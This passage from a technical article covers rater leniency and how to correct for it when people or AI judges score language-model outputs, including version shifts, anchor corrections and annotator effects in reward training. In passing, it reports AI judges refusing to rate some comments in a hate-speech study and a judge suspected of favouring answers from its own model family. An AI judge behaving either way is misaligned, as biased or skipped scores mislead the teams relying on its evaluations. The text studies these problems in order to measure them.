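The reanalysis by Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish is the clearest attempt so far to rerank AI models with this method. In its data, 15 raters gave 6,312 ratings for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality to summaries from 19 sources. Scores cluster strongly at the top of the scale, with many 7s for accuracy and coherence. Two raters agreed exactly on accuracy 68.5% of the time, but quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.50 for accuracy and 0.31 for coherence.

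They compared three rankings. T5 ranked first among the models by raw average, followed by a model that OpenAI had trained on human-written news summaries and then the larger of two models trained with human feedback. Fitting a Rasch-type model without rater terms moved the larger feedback model up to second. Adding rater terms moved both feedback models above T5 and even above the human-written summaries.

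That is a big change. In OpenAI's original figures for overall quality, T5 averaged 5.92, the larger feedback model 5.25 and the smaller one 4.86. Summary length could also explain those gaps. The feedback models had learned to summarize Reddit posts and wrote about 170 characters, compared with T5's 316. Shorter summaries leave more out, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that coverage strongly predicted the overall score.

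The new ranking is hard to interpret because each source had its own fit, and the fits have separate zero points, just as groups of raters that share no outputs do. Adding 2 logits to both the quality of source M's summaries and the severity of its raters leaves every predicted rating the same. Whether M ranks above source N therefore depends on where the zero is set in each fit, and the paper doesn't report the rule it used.

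Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the larger feedback model's rise to its raters' severity. But a shifted zero point would also make both the model's quality and its raters' severity look high.

Setting the average severity to zero in every fit would make the sources comparable only if the same raters had scored them all and been equally strict each time. In that case, the raw averages would already have been fair. The order could still change somewhat without any rater effect, because a run of 7s counts for much more in logits than in points. The order had already changed in the second ranking, which had no rater terms.

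Sachdeva and Boudol faced the same problem when they fitted their hate-speech scale once to human ratings and once to AI ratings. They could compare distances within each scale, such as the gap between two questions, but not the values themselves. So they shifted one scale until the question about sentiment had the same difficulty on both. Any such link assumes that the chosen item is equally difficult in both sets of ratings.

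The separate fits also had little data. If the 6,312 ratings were spread evenly, each source's fit would have about 332 ratings, or about 22 per rater. The model had to estimate a severity and five free thresholds for each rater from those 22 ratings. Only 371 summaries, about 20 per source, had two or more raters, and linking 15 raters into one group takes at least 14 doubly rated summaries. In some of the 19 fits, the raters may not all have been linked.

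A joint analysis would avoid most of this. The joint model that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish couldn't estimate included source as an extra facet. It probably failed because each summary belongs to one source, so we can add a constant to the source term and subtract it from the quality of all that source's summaries without changing the predicted ratings. The analyst can instead leave out the source term, fit all 19 sources together with one severity per rater, and then average the estimated qualities by source. All 371 doubly rated summaries would then help link the raters. This model assumes that a rater is equally strict with every source, which the analyst can test by looking for sources where that rater's residuals are mostly positive or mostly negative.

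Until someone does this, the reranking isn't good evidence that the raw order was wrong.

### Safety ratings of chatbot conversations

DICES is a public dataset in which 123 people judged the safety of 350 conversations between a chatbot and users who were trying to provoke it. *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments* (Niu, Bradley et al., 2025) uses a random subset of 5 raters and 100 conversations. The raters answered "no", "unsure" or "yes" to six questions about problems such as harm, bias and misinformation.

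Because "yes" means harm, a "severe" rater here is one who rarely reports harm, so the most severe rater was the most lenient toward the chatbot. Severities ranged from −0.83 to 1.66 logits, a difference of 2.49. For the same conversation and question, the odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring answers were therefore 12 times as high for the least severe rater as for the most severe. Every rater's infit was between 0.89 and 1.16, which indicates that each rater was consistent even though their standards differed.

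Every rater judged all 100 conversations, so severity couldn't affect the ranking. With complete data, the Rasch estimates always put outputs in the same order as their total scores. The model is useful here for diagnosis, and fitting it revealed two problems with the questionnaire.

"Unsure" was never the most probable answer at any level of harm. This happens when thresholds are out of order. If the step from "no" to "unsure" has a threshold of 1 and the step from "unsure" to "yes" has a threshold of −1, then a rating likely to pass the first is even more likely to pass the second. Niu and colleagues suggest asking a plain yes-or-no question or defining "unsure" more clearly. Thresholds can be out of order even when raters agree well, as Sachdeva and Boudol found with AI raters on a question about violence.

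The six questions also measured more than one thing. A single-factor model fitted badly, and another test suggested three factors. A conversation can be politically biased without being misinformed, so one "safety" estimate per conversation combines different faults.

It is also debatable whether to correct these severities. DICES deliberately includes raters of different genders and ethnicities because people disagree about harm. A fair average describes a rater in the middle of the pool, and when the pool is 5 raters drawn from 123, the middle depends largely on which 5 were drawn. For data like this, it makes more sense to report the distribution of opinions than to adjust everyone to one standard.

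### Extensions and what they cost

The basic model gives each rater a single severity value. With 15 raters, four criteria and a 7-point scale, it has 22 free parameters besides the outputs' qualities: 14 rater severities, 3 criterion difficulties and 5 scale thresholds. Researchers have added many more parameters, and each addition needs its own kind of data.

| Addition | Extra values | What the data must contain |
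|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds for each criterion | 15 | Every category in use on every criterion |
| Separate thresholds for each rater | 70 | Every category in use by every rater |
| Severity that varies by rater and criterion | 42 | Shared outputs scored on each criterion |
| Consistency for each rater | 14 | Shared outputs of clearly different quality |
| Influence of the previous output, for each rater | 15 | The order in which each rater worked |

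Separate thresholds for each rater can describe central tendency. A rater who avoids the ends of the scale has widely spaced thresholds, because an output must be very good to earn a 7. But the estimate of each threshold depends on ratings in the two categories next to it, and most of OpenAI's raters seldom used the low categories.

*Generalized* models account for each rater's consistency by multiplying the whole right-hand side by a slope for that rater, and they give more weight to scores from raters with steep slopes. Estimating the slopes requires raters to share outputs that span a wide range of quality, for the same reason that straight-line corrections needed more overlap than constant ones.

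*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) combines most of these extensions and adds two that depend on the order of work. It also gives each rater a separate bias towards each output. Estimating this bias requires multiple criteria, because it can't be distinguished from noise when a rater gives each output only one score. Without the bias term, the model would treat a rater's four scores for a summary as four independent pieces of evidence, even if one overall impression produced them all.

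The first dynamic effect is contrast with the previous output. In the model, a rater's bias towards the current output has a mean of

$$\rho_j \, \theta_{\text{previous}}$$

where a positive $\rho_j$ means that the rater is stricter after seeing something good. If $\rho_j$ is 0.2, following an output of quality 2 instead of −2 makes the rater 0.8 logits stricter on average. In the earlier example, this would lower an average rater's expected score from about 4.2 to 3.8. Shuffling each rater's queue separately spreads the effect across outputs without any model.

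To account for the other effect, practice, the model lets the raters' ability to tell good outputs from bad ones change smoothly over the session, so it can rise as they warm up and fall as they tire. All the raters share one curve, so the model has to estimate only about ten extra values.

Gradual drift in leniency differs from both effects and needs a different extension or repeated anchors. Drift is a risk when models improve during a project. In OpenAI's 2019 work, labellers adjusted to the changing outputs and their absolute scores moved. In the later summarization project, the researchers included the same kind of comparison, between a baseline model's summaries and human-written ones, in most batches. The preference rate stayed roughly constant, and the check required no rater model.

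The number of raters limits these models too. With only about five raters, Mignemi and colleagues advise against estimating how raters vary in general, and instead set a separate prior for each rater. The estimates then depend more on those priors.

### Must the data fit the model?

If ratings fit the basic model badly, an analyst can extend the model or question the ratings. Followers of Rasch insist on questioning the ratings. Sachdeva and Boudol describe poor fit as information about the items, the raters or the idea being measured, not as a problem to solve by adjusting the model. Winsteps even calls the underlying quantity the truth and says that data points that don't fit the model distort that truth.

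Their main argument is *invariance*. If one rater scores two outputs on the same criterion, the log-odds differ by

$$\theta_1 - \theta_2$$

whoever the rater is. Once raters have slopes, the difference becomes $a_j(\theta_1 - \theta_2)$ and depends on the rater. Totals also stop being sufficient. Two outputs with the same raters and the same total can receive different quality estimates because a different rater gave the higher score. That is hard to justify to a student who failed, though perhaps less so to a team that is choosing between language models.

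Mignemi and colleagues object that the basic model assumes all raters are equally consistent, which may be unrealistic. When raters differ in consistency, the model still gives a careless rater's scores the same weight as a careful one's. The model's invariance holds for actual ratings only to the extent that they fit it.

Making data fit the model has drawbacks. Merging answer categories improved the calibration of the human version of the hate-speech scale, but it left several five-point questions with only two categories. This loses some detail but is easy to defend if people couldn't tell the merged categories apart. Removing raters who fit badly is riskier, because an expert who catches what others miss can fit as badly as someone who isn't paying attention.

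The choice depends partly on whether rating is still under way. During a pilot, keeping to the Rasch model is useful because poor fit leads people to fix the rubric or talk to the rater, whereas a more flexible model might fit the ratings anyway and hide the problem. Once the ratings are in and can't be repeated, there is little reason to leave out a rater slope that the data clearly support. If the systems rank the same with and without the slope, the choice doesn't affect a decision based on that ranking.

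Researchers have also recently questioned whether the estimates can be trusted on AI data. Rasch models are part of *item response theory*, a broader family of models increasingly used to analyse how language models answer benchmark questions. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated such answers under 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks. The classical estimation methods were sometimes too slow for large benchmarks, and the faster ones could rank models unreliably when there were few models or when abilities weren't normally distributed.

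Those simulations had no raters, so the results don't carry over directly to rating data. But rating data often has the same awkward structure, with a dozen raters, thousands of outputs, and qualities that cluster because the outputs come from a few strong systems and a few weak ones. A team can check how much this matters for its own project by simulating ratings from made-up qualities and severities, using its actual assignment of outputs to raters, then fitting the model and comparing its estimates with the made-up values.

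## Correcting AI judges whose leniency changes with model, version and prompt

An AI judge can often score every output, which is rarely practical for people. Sunkavalli collected more than 110,000 essay scores from AI judges for about $460. When one judge scores everything, its constant leniency cancels out of any comparison between outputs. But "one judge" here means one version of one model with one prompt. If any of these changes partway through, the outputs fall into slices with effectively different raters. The usual causes are:

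- **Version changes.** The provider updates the model, and the new version scores all later outputs.
- **Routing.** A cheap judge scores most outputs and a stronger one gets the difficult cases, or each language has its own judge.
- **Refusals.** A judge declines to score some outputs.
- **Mixed panels.** People score some of the outputs and an AI judge scores the rest.

AI raters are unlikely to refuse comments at random. Sachdeva and Boudol gave nine AI raters 5,990 social media comments, many of them hateful. Seven rated every comment, but Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 44 and Kimi K2.5 refused 104. On a smaller set of 70, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 8. If those 8 were 2 points more hateful than the rest, leaving them out would lower Sonnet's average by 0.23 points, even if Sonnet were no more lenient than the other raters. Comparing raters only on comments that all of them rated avoids this problem.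 Refusals can also depend on the service used to access a model. Kimi refused 5 of the 70 comments through its developer's own service and none through OpenRouter, a third-party service.

### Twelve judges on the same essays

Sunkavalli had every judge score the same essays, so differences between slices couldn't affect the comparison. The 2,377 essays included the 977 Portuguese practice essays described earlier and 1,400 English ones from four school writing tasks. Twelve judges from four providers scored the Portuguese essays, and eleven scored the English ones because Claude Sonnet 4 had become unavailable. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and the main analyses before collecting any scores.

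The judges' correlations with the human scores did not reveal the 219-point spread in leniency on the Portuguese essays. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick both had a correlation of .53, but Sonnet's scores averaged 149 points lower.

Leniency also accounts for much more of the disagreement among these judges than among conference reviewers. Based on Sunkavalli's variances, removing leniency would cut the variance of the difference between two judges' scores by 42%. The equivalent figure for the NeurIPS 2014 reviewers is 16%.

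Sunkavalli then tested whether correcting for leniency changes which judge looks best. Sunkavalli ranked the judges by weighted kappa, a measure of agreement with human scores that leniency can lower. Sunkavalli then estimated each judge's leniency on half of the essays, subtracted it from the scores on the other half, and ranked the judges again. Sixteen pairs of judges changed places, but the largest reversal was .029, far below the .107 that chance could produce. The top five judges were only .031 apart before the correction, so the test was too weak to show which of them was best, with or without it. Because the test ranked only judges, it also doesn't show whether leniency changes the ranking of the systems they score.

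### A new version is a new rater

In the earlier example, a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two year groups and saw a false decline. The two versions scored none of the same essays, so a component search would find two separate groups, no matter how many essays each version scored.

All five version changes in Sunkavalli's study shifted the scores by more than chance could explain, and not in a consistent direction:

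| Change of judge | Shift in average score (out of 1000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

Switching the AI judge from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 shifted its scores by 0.74 SDs of the human scores. Sunkavalli simulated a correction using 100 anchor essays per version. The correction reduced the false decline in scores to 0.1 points on average, but the error remaining after a single use had an SD of 6.6 points.

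That error is about what we would expect if both versions score the same anchors. The correction is then

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(y_{i,\text{new}} - y_{i,\text{old}}\right)$$

and the human scores cancel out. With a different set of 100 human-scored essays for each version, the error would be about 22 points, because a judge disagrees with people about single essays far more than it disagrees with its own successor. So a team can link two versions without any human scores, as long as both have scored the same outputs. The safest habit is to score a fixed set with every version while it is still available, since a provider may withdraw the old one without much warning.

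The same set can reveal unannounced changes. Rescoring 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the fifth, the 19-point Opus shift, took about 100 essays.

A version change can also alter a judge's scoring in ways that a shift in its average score doesn't capture. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) compared old and new versions of three open-weight models as judges of machine learning research proposals.

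| Change of judge | Shift in average score | Share of the top 30% that changed | Pairs of proposals with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter (could be zero) | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% | 86% |

The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments about each one. Subtracting a constant can't separate proposals that have the same score. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and the problem didn't appear when the same model reviewed code.

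Some of the change in the top 30% is noise, because a judge that scores everything twice also puts somewhat different outputs in the top 30%. For Qwen, 12 of the 37 percentage points of change exceeded that noise, and for Gemma, 35 of the 39 did.

Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 judge calls before any switch. If the new version gives most anchors the same score, the team shouldn't use it. If it reorders the anchors by more than repeated scoring would, the team should rescore the old outputs or keep the old version. Recalibrating is enough only if the order holds and the overall level of the scores shifts.

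The test can understate the problem if the anchors are too clear-cut. When Zhang and Yang tried it on the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the two versions put 12.5% of the anchor proposals on opposite sides of the cutoff, compared with 33% of proposals in the wider pool. Half of the anchors were deliberately clean or flawed, so a smaller share probably lay near the cutoff.

### How many anchors, and which correction

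Putting a judge on the human scale, rather than just its predecessor's, requires human scores. Sunkavalli compared three ways of using them. An *offset* subtracts the judge's average error on the anchors. A *linear* correction also stretches or squeezes the scale. *Equipercentile* mapping matches ranks, so a score higher than 70% of the judge's other scores becomes the human score that is higher than 70% of human scores.

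The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error on essays outside the anchor set, averaged over the judges. The last two columns give shares of all essays for Nova Lite with a pass mark of 600.

| Correction | Anchors | Typical error | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Offset | 10 | 167 | | |
| Offset | 30 | 162 | | |
| Offset | 100 | 160 | 10% | 16% |
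| Linear | 100 | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile | 100 | 178 | 14% | 14% |

Ten anchors give most of the gain. If a judge's errors on single essays have an SD of $s$ around its average error, then correcting with $n$ anchors leaves a typical error of

$$s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}}$$

With $s$ at 159, this gives 167, 162 and 160, matching the table. Unlimited anchors would reduce the error by only one more point, because the rest comes from disagreement about individual essays.

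This disagreement affects many pass/fail decisions. Even with 100 anchors, Nova Lite puts 26% of the essays on the wrong side of the pass mark. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the twelve judges is fit to make these decisions without human help.

Sunkavalli says that equipercentile mapping did badly because it overfits, but simple arithmetic explains the result without overfitting. If human scores have an SD of $\sigma_h$ and the judge's correlation with them is $r$, the two kinds of correction have typical errors of

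$$\text{regression line: } \sigma_h\sqrt{1 - r^2} \qquad \text{matching the human spread: } \sigma_h\sqrt{2(1 - r)}$$

even with unlimited anchors. In Sunkavalli's data, $\sigma_h$ is about 180 and the average $r$ is .515, which gives 154 and 177. These match the linear and equipercentile results almost perfectly. (Sunkavalli calls the linear method "linear equating", which usually means matching the spread, but an error of 154 suggests it was a regression.)

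A regression line has the smaller error because it pulls extreme scores toward the average. As a result, the corrected scores have only about half the spread of the human scores. If scores are normally distributed, 7% of human scores are more than 1.5 SDs above the mean, but only 0.2% of corrected scores are that high. Equipercentile mapping preserves the 7% share but makes larger errors on individual essays. Regression is therefore better for estimating one essay's score, and equipercentile mapping is better for estimating how many essays reach a standard.

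Another comparison, *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026), tested 17 corrections on five datasets with 5-point scales, and a version of equipercentile mapping ranked first overall. One of the three measures was how closely the corrected scores matched the human distribution, which this method is designed to match. But it also did well on individual scores, cutting the median error from 0.77 to 0.53 points, within 0.01 of the best method. The short scale helps explain the method's top ranking, because it has far fewer values to map than the 26 possible totals on the Brazilian exam.

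More flexible corrections need more anchors. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that a linear Bayesian correction gave the better distribution of scores with 100 anchors per rubric, while a neural network that reshapes the whole distribution did better on every measure with 1,500. Subasic and colleagues found that stopping at a fixed 100 or 200 anchors worked better than five automatic stopping rules. They recommend a separate correction for each task. None of their methods worked well on BiGGen Bench, where each question has its own rubric.

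Correlation becomes useful again after a linear correction, because the typical error then depends only on $r$ and the spread of the human scores. For the twelve judges, that error would range from about 149 to 159. The correction would reduce Sonnet 4.6's error from 243 to about 153 and Llama 3.3's from 183 to about 156. It would therefore be a mistake to reject a judge for harshness that an anchor set can correct.

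### Prompts and topics

An offset measured with one prompt may be wrong for another. Sunkavalli had the judges give the same Portuguese essays a single overall score instead of five separate marks. This changed the judges' leniency relative to the human scores, with shifts ranging from a 142-point decrease to a 74-point increase. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's replies are, shifted leniency by at most 9 points.

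Prompts also affect right-or-wrong verdicts. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models check 600 answers to difficult questions against reference answers. They varied the prompt and the amount of reasoning, for a total of 60 judge designs, which averaged 96.5% accuracy. They define leniency as the share of a judge's mistakes that accept a wrong answer. It was 81% with a short prompt and 52% with a long, detailed one. Switching models changed it by up to 56 percentage points, while reducing the reasoning effort made no real difference.

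These shifts are large, but they involve a small number of mistakes. If a judge errs on 3.5% of answers, the tested model's accuracy looks 2.2 points too high when 81% of those errors are lenient and 0.1 points too high when 52% are. Rewriting the prompt could lower a model's measured accuracy by about 2 points, enough to change the ranking of models with similar scores. The true figure may differ, because most of the verdicts treated as correct came from agreement among the judges themselves, which hides any mistake that nearly all of them made.

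Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most lenient judge. In every design, at least 97% of its mistakes were lenient. All the answers came from another Gemini model, so Vaugrante and Hagendorff suspect favouritism. But without answers from other models, they can't distinguish favouritism from general leniency.

In their study of leniency by topic, Sachdeva and Boudol used the anchored Rasch model described earlier to place nine AI raters on the hate-speech scale that people had calibrated. All nine called comments hateful more readily than the median person did, so replacing a team's human raters with any of these models would make the same comments seem more hateful. The severities ran from −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B, which means Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were about three times GPT-5.4's.

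Across 33 models, more capable ones tended to flag less hate speech (a correlation of 0.52 between severity and a general capability index). Upgrading the judge could therefore make hate speech appear to fall even if it hadn't.

One severity estimate per rater wasn't enough, however. The AI raters were especially quick to call a comment "hate speech" but generally slower than people to say that it dehumanized a group or called for violence or genocide. For one comment about violence against disabled people, 75% of human raters saw a call for genocide, compared with 11% of the AI raters. All nine models also flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall severity predicted, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. A correction based on one mix of topics will therefore be wrong for a slice with another mix. Reversing the order of the questions also made four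 of the nine models significantly less likely to choose the more hateful answers.

Correcting for average severity also leaves disagreement about individual cases. Cong and colleagues measured how far the ratings of each summary differed from their Rasch models' predictions, separately for people and AI judges. Even for the three human experts and the seven larger models, the rank correlation between the two groups' deviations was only 0.09. Erratic scores from a panel of AI judges are therefore weak evidence of which summaries people find hard to rate.

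### Leniency that changes with quality

Some judges compress the scale, scoring weak work too high and strong work too low. Sunkavalli's judges scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays an average of 62 points above the human scores, and the strongest fifth an average of 216 points below.

Part of this is an artifact of *regression to the mean*. Suppose true quality and the noise in the human scores both have an SD of 1, and an AI judge measures true quality perfectly. Essays that humans score 2 points above average are partly good and partly lucky, so their true quality is on average only 1 point above. The AI judge scores them accurately and therefore looks 1 point too harsh. Likewise, it looks 1 point too lenient on essays that humans score 2 points below average.

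A second human score solves the problem. Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by the first rater's scores and compared the judges with the second rater, whose noise did not affect the sorting. In the example, the second rater would also average 1 point above the mean on the top essays, and the judge would correctly look neither harsh nor lenient.

The mixed results described earlier for the four English sets come from this check. The median slope was equivalent to 14% and 27% of the scale on the two sets with compression, and 8% on the set with the reverse pattern. The Portuguese essays had only one human score each, so Sunkavalli treats their figures as upper limits.

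One constant per judge can't correct compression. Suppose a judge turns every 2-point difference in quality into a 1-point difference in score, and is accurate for outputs of quality 6:

| | Weak model's outputs | Strong model's outputs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True mean quality | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Judge's average | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Offset from anchors of average quality 6 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Offset from anchors of quality 8 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
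| Correct linear mapping | 4 | 8 | 4 |

Correcting the scores with an offset leaves the gap between the models at half its true size, whichever anchors are used. The choice of anchors only changes which model's score is right. A linear mapping needs anchors across the whole range of quality.

The new version of Gemma in Zhang and Yang's study is harder to correct for. It was 0.80 SD stricter than the old version on weak proposals and 0.43 SD more lenient on strong ones. These differences nearly cancel in the overall shift of 0.11, so subtracting 0.11 would be wrong for nearly every proposal. Regression to the mean can't explain this pattern, because the study compares two AI judges and uses the human scores only to sort the proposals. Even a linear mapping fitted to the whole pool explained less than 8% of the variation in the gap between versions.

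### Human scores from every slice

If the aim is to compare the averages of slices, for example one per AI model, a team doesn't need to know why a judge's leniency varies. It can have people score a random sample from each slice and calculate

$$\text{corrected average} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i}_{\text{judge, all outputs}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i - y_i)}_{\text{human minus judge, sample}}$$

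where $y_i$ is the judge's score and $h_i$ the human one. This is the simplest form of *prediction-powered inference*. Whatever the judge's average leniency in that slice, it cancels out.

Human scores can correct an AI judge's leniency only on the kinds of answers they cover. Suppose a judge is 0.5 points too lenient on English answers and 0.5 points too strict on Thai ones. If people score only English answers, the team will subtract 0.5 from everything, and the Thai answers will end up 1 point too low instead of 0.5. Scoring more English answers won't help. If people instead score a random sample of all answers, 90% English and 10% Thai, and the team subtracts the average error from everything, the overall average will be right but the Thai answers will still be 0.9 points too low.

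The sample must also be random within the slice. Checking only the outputs the judge scored low would cause the same bias as escalation.

How much the judge adds depends on its correlation with people. If the judge has scored many more outputs than people have, and the formula gives its scores their best weight, $n$ human scores are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1 - r^2}$$

human scores on their own. With a correlation of .515, 100 human scores become worth 136. With .9, they would be worth 526. For judges like Sunkavalli's, then, most of the precision still comes from people.

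Pass/fail verdicts need a slightly different formula. Suppose a judge catches 80% of a model's failures and wrongly flags 10% of its good answers. If 20% of the answers are failures, the judge flags $0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.1$, or 24%. Working backwards gives the true rate:

$$\frac{0.24 - 0.10}{0.80 - 0.10} = 0.20$$

Suppose another model also fails 20% of the time, but its style leads the judge to flag 20% of its good answers. The judge then flags 32% of all its answers, and correcting with the old error rates gives an estimated failure rate of 31%. The second model looks much worse than the first only because those error rates were estimated from human-scored answers by the first model.

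In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, keeping the error rates within a range that is plausible given the human-scored sample. A version that lets the error rates vary with the judge's confidence had up to 30% less squared error than the best alternative, with the largest gains when human labels were scarce. The method assumes that the human-scored and judge-scored answers come from the same model, so each new model needs its own human-scored sample.

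Teams often pool the slices instead. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used a panel of AI judges to score diagnoses from AI models and from hospital wards. It calibrated the panel on 300 expert scores of AI diagnoses but only 30 of ward diagnoses. Calibration made the panel's average error over all 330 zero by construction, so that average is little evidence of accuracy on ward diagnoses. If the panel were 1 point harsher on ward diagnoses than on AI ones, a single offset would leave the ward scores 0.91 points too low.

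Pooling can also shrink real differences between models. In the diagnosis study, the gap between the best and worst scores fell from 29% to 13% after calibration. The panel may have exaggerated the gap, but the method could also have shrunk it, because it predicts human scores from the panel's scores and, like a regression line, pulls those predictions toward the average. Suppose two models truly differ by 1 point, and both the quality of each model's outputs and the judge's noise have an SD of 1. The judge's raw averages also differ by 1 point. A regression line fitted to equal numbers of outputs from both models has a slope of 0.56, so the calibrated averages differ by only 0.56. Among outputs with the same judge score, those from the better model are better on average, but the line predicts the same human score for both models.

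According to *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), a calibration carries over to a new model or setting only if the same judge score still implies the same human score on average. The paper includes a test for when this fails. A simple version of the test is to have people score a few dozen randomly chosen outputs from the new model and check whether the calibrated scores match the human scores on average.

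## Preference comparisons and annotator models in reward training

Much of the human feedback that trains language models consists of comparisons rather than scores. An *annotator* (a rater whose judgments become training data) reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers fit a *reward model*, usually a language model adapted to output a single number, so that it tends to give higher numbers to the answers annotators picked than to the ones they rejected. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

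Most reward models use the *Bradley–Terry model* to turn these numbers into choices. If two answers have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that an annotator picks answer 1 is

$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

With rewards of 2 and 1, people pick answer 1 73% of the time. Now give annotator $j$ a leniency of $b_j$, which raises that person's opinion of both answers:

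$$\frac{e^{r_1 + b_j}}{e^{r_1 + b_j} + e^{r_2 + b_j}} = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

An annotator's constant leniency cancels in a preference comparison, just as it does in the difference between two scores from one rater. This holds however prompts are assigned, so the leniency causes no bias even if one annotator gets all the hard prompts.

Everything else that the two answers share cancels too, including the difficulty of the prompt. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* that rewards of 100 and 50 fit a choice exactly as well as rewards of 50 and 0. We can therefore add any constant to the rewards of all the answers to one prompt without changing the fit, as if each prompt were a separate group in the component search. A reward model's scores still look comparable across prompts,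 but nobody judged answers to different prompts against each other, so that comparison depends on how the network generalises. This does little harm in reinforcement learning, where the chatbot chooses among answers to one prompt. It matters more if a team discards training examples below a fixed reward. Also, if both answers are dangerous, the comparison records only which one is less bad.

### What doesn't cancel

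Annotators differ in more than leniency. A fuller model is

$$P_j(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \sigma\big(a_j\,[(r_1 + t_{1j}) - (r_2 + t_{2j})]\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

where $a_j$ is how sharply the annotator discriminates and $t_{ij}$ is the annotator's personal taste for answer $i$.

Suppose a sharp annotator ($a = 2$) judges all the coding prompts and a dull one ($a = 0.5$) judges all the essays, and the true quality gap between the two answers is always 1. The sharp annotator picks the better answer 88% of the time and the dull one 62%. Fitting an ordinary reward model to these choices gives gaps of 2 for code and 0.5 for essays, so the same difference in quality appears four times as large in code.

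An annotator's willingness to declare ties also affects the inferred gap between two answers. Suppose the true gap is 1, and the annotator forms a noisy impression of it and calls a tie whenever that impression falls between -1 and 1. The better answer then wins 50% of the time, the worse one wins 12%, and 38% are ties. The team would estimate a gap of 1.43 if it dropped the ties, or 0.80 if it counted each tie as half a win for each answer.

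Teams that convert ratings into comparisons also create ties. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had people rate chatbots' answers on a slider that recorded scores from 1 to 100. The data for *P-GenRM* (2026), a reward model that adapts to individual users, exclude pairs of these answers whose scores differ by less than 10%. A rater who scores every answer between 70 and 75 therefore contributes no comparisons, however firm their preferences.

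An annotator's tastes don't cancel in a comparison, because they apply to one answer more than the other. An annotator who likes long answers is more likely to choose the longer one. If most annotators share this taste, it becomes part of the reward, and if only one has it, it still affects the reward for the prompts that person judged.

### Translations judged one at a time and side by side

Seeing two answers together might also make people more consistent. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, tested this on ten pairs of translation systems, five for Chinese to English and five for English to German. Professional translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two shown together, and said which of two was better. The same three people judged each translation by all three methods.

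| | One at a time, marking errors | Two together, marking errors | Two together, picking the better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English–German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| System pairs with a significant difference | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement was low under every method, and only one of the improvements was large.

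Each annotator marked errors more consistently when the translations were shown together. The improvement in agreement doesn't come from removing constant leniency, which had already cancelled in the one-at-a-time method, because Song and colleagues calculated agreement from which translation each person preferred and the same person had scored both. When two translations contained the same error, annotators working on one at a time often marked it in one and missed it in the other. Showing the translations together raised the consistency of these marks from 27% to 68% for Chinese–English and from 45% to 79% for English–German. Some of this increase may have another cause, because the one-at-a-time ratings date from 2023 and the side-by-side ratings from 2024.

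All three methods ranked the same system higher in nine of the ten pairs. In the tenth, the simple choice reversed the order, but 37% of its judgments were ties and the difference was not significant. Song and colleagues estimate that the simple choice costs about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time, so it is attractive when a team needs only a ranking.

### Ratings as training labels

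Some teams train the reward model to predict each rating directly, so the labels include each annotator's leniency. Subtracting each annotator's average from their scores helps only if the sets of outputs they rate differ less in quality than the annotators differ in leniency. Safety work often fails to meet this condition, because teams may send harmful prompts to specialists.

Suppose annotators A and B are equally lenient. A scores 100 answers to ordinary prompts, with an average of 7. B scores 100 answers to harmful prompts, which the chatbot often handles badly, with an average of 3. Centring and adding back the overall average of 5 lowers A's labels by 2 and raises B's by 2:

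| Answer | Annotator | Original label | Centred label |
|---|---|---|---|
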